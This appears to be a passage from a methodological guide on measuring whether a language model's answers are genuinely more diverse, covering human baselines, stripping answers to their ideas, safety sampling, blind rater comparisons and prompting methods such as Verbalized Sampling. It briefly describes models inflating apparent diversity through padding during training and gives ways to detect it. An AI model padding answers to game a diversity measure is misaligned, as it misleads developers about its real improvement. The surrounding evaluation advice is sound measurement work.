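Human answers are hard to collect because people may get them from a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend attention checks and some way of verifying where the answers came from. For a few dozen prompts, a supervised session without internet access would be safer. If 30 people each answer a prompt once, their answers form 435 pairs. If 87 of those pairs give the same idea, the human match rate is 20%, and the developer can divide the model's match rate by this figure to get the collision ratio. The people should resemble the chatbot's users.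 A model whose answers are more varied than theirs isn't always at fault, since someone brainstorming with a chatbot may want ideas that few people would think of. Whether a model fails this check therefore also depends on what raters think of the extra ideas.

Stripping an answer means cutting it down to what the user asked for. The wallet answers become the names of shops, a story becomes a short summary of its plot, and a mathematical solution becomes its final answer. An editor who doesn't know which model wrote an answer should do the cutting, or check a sample if software does it. When the user asked for advice, the editor should keep the main reason for each suggestion, because removing it would hide improvements in depth. Suppose the old model gives 2.5 different ideas in ten answers and the new one gives 5.0. If stripping reduces those figures to 2.4 and 3.0, about three-quarters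 of the increase was padding. The developer can also look for padding during training by tracking the length of answers, the share in an unexpected language and the amount of text after the final answer. A sudden rise in any of these is a reason to read some answers before continuing.

The developer should average correctness over all the answers to each question. Research on diversity often reports the share of problems a model solves at least once in several attempts, which can hide a serious loss of accuracy for users who ask only once. When Chen and colleagues gave diversity a very high weight on grade-school problems, accuracy on a single attempt fell from 76.7% to 63.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%.

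Safety tests need more than one answer per prompt, because a more varied model may give an unsafe answer only occasionally. If 1% of its answers to risky requests are unsafe, about 10% of those requests will produce at least one unsafe answer in ten tries. The tests should also include ordinary open-ended prompts, because Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed unsafe answers to prompts that had not asked for any.

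In the blind comparison, each person sees about five answers from each model to the same prompt, with the two sets in random order. Chen and colleagues asked people only which set was more diverse, and a set can win that comparison by varying its formatting. A better question is "Which set would give you more useful ideas?" With 200 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a 60% preference for the new model would be convincing but 54% would not. A separate group can compare the stripped versions. If people prefer the new model only when they see the full answers, the preference comes from its explanations, and the developer has to decide whether users want them. Raters who did well on the planted-item test are best suited to making these comparisons.

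Training should be compared with prompting, which costs far less. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, for example, "Generate five jokes about coffee with their corresponding probabilities." A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but asking for a distribution leads it to include less typical jokes, because a list with only one joke would not be a typical distribution. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, with no training. The paper measured diversity by distance in meaning, so a developer should still count the ideas.

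Simpler changes to the prompt may add less variety than they appear to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor. One, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled a measure of how widely the answers spread in meaning, from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, so the effect on ideas remains uncertain.

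Prompting for variety can also fail to increase it. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested a method called String Seed of Thought, in which the model first writes a random string and uses it to choose an answer. When asked to name shades of blue, the model gave about 16 different shades with this method, slightly fewer than without it. A developer should therefore try several prompts on a separate set of questions and use the best one for the comparison.

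The comparison should also match how people will use the chatbot. With verbalized sampling, the model writes five answers in one reply, and having the earlier ones in its context helps it avoid repetition. That suits a user who wants a list. If each user needs only one answer, the software has to generate all five and pick one at random, which costs about five times as much per reply. In that case, a trained model that gives the same variety one answer at a time may be worth the cost of training, even if it doesn't produce more ideas.
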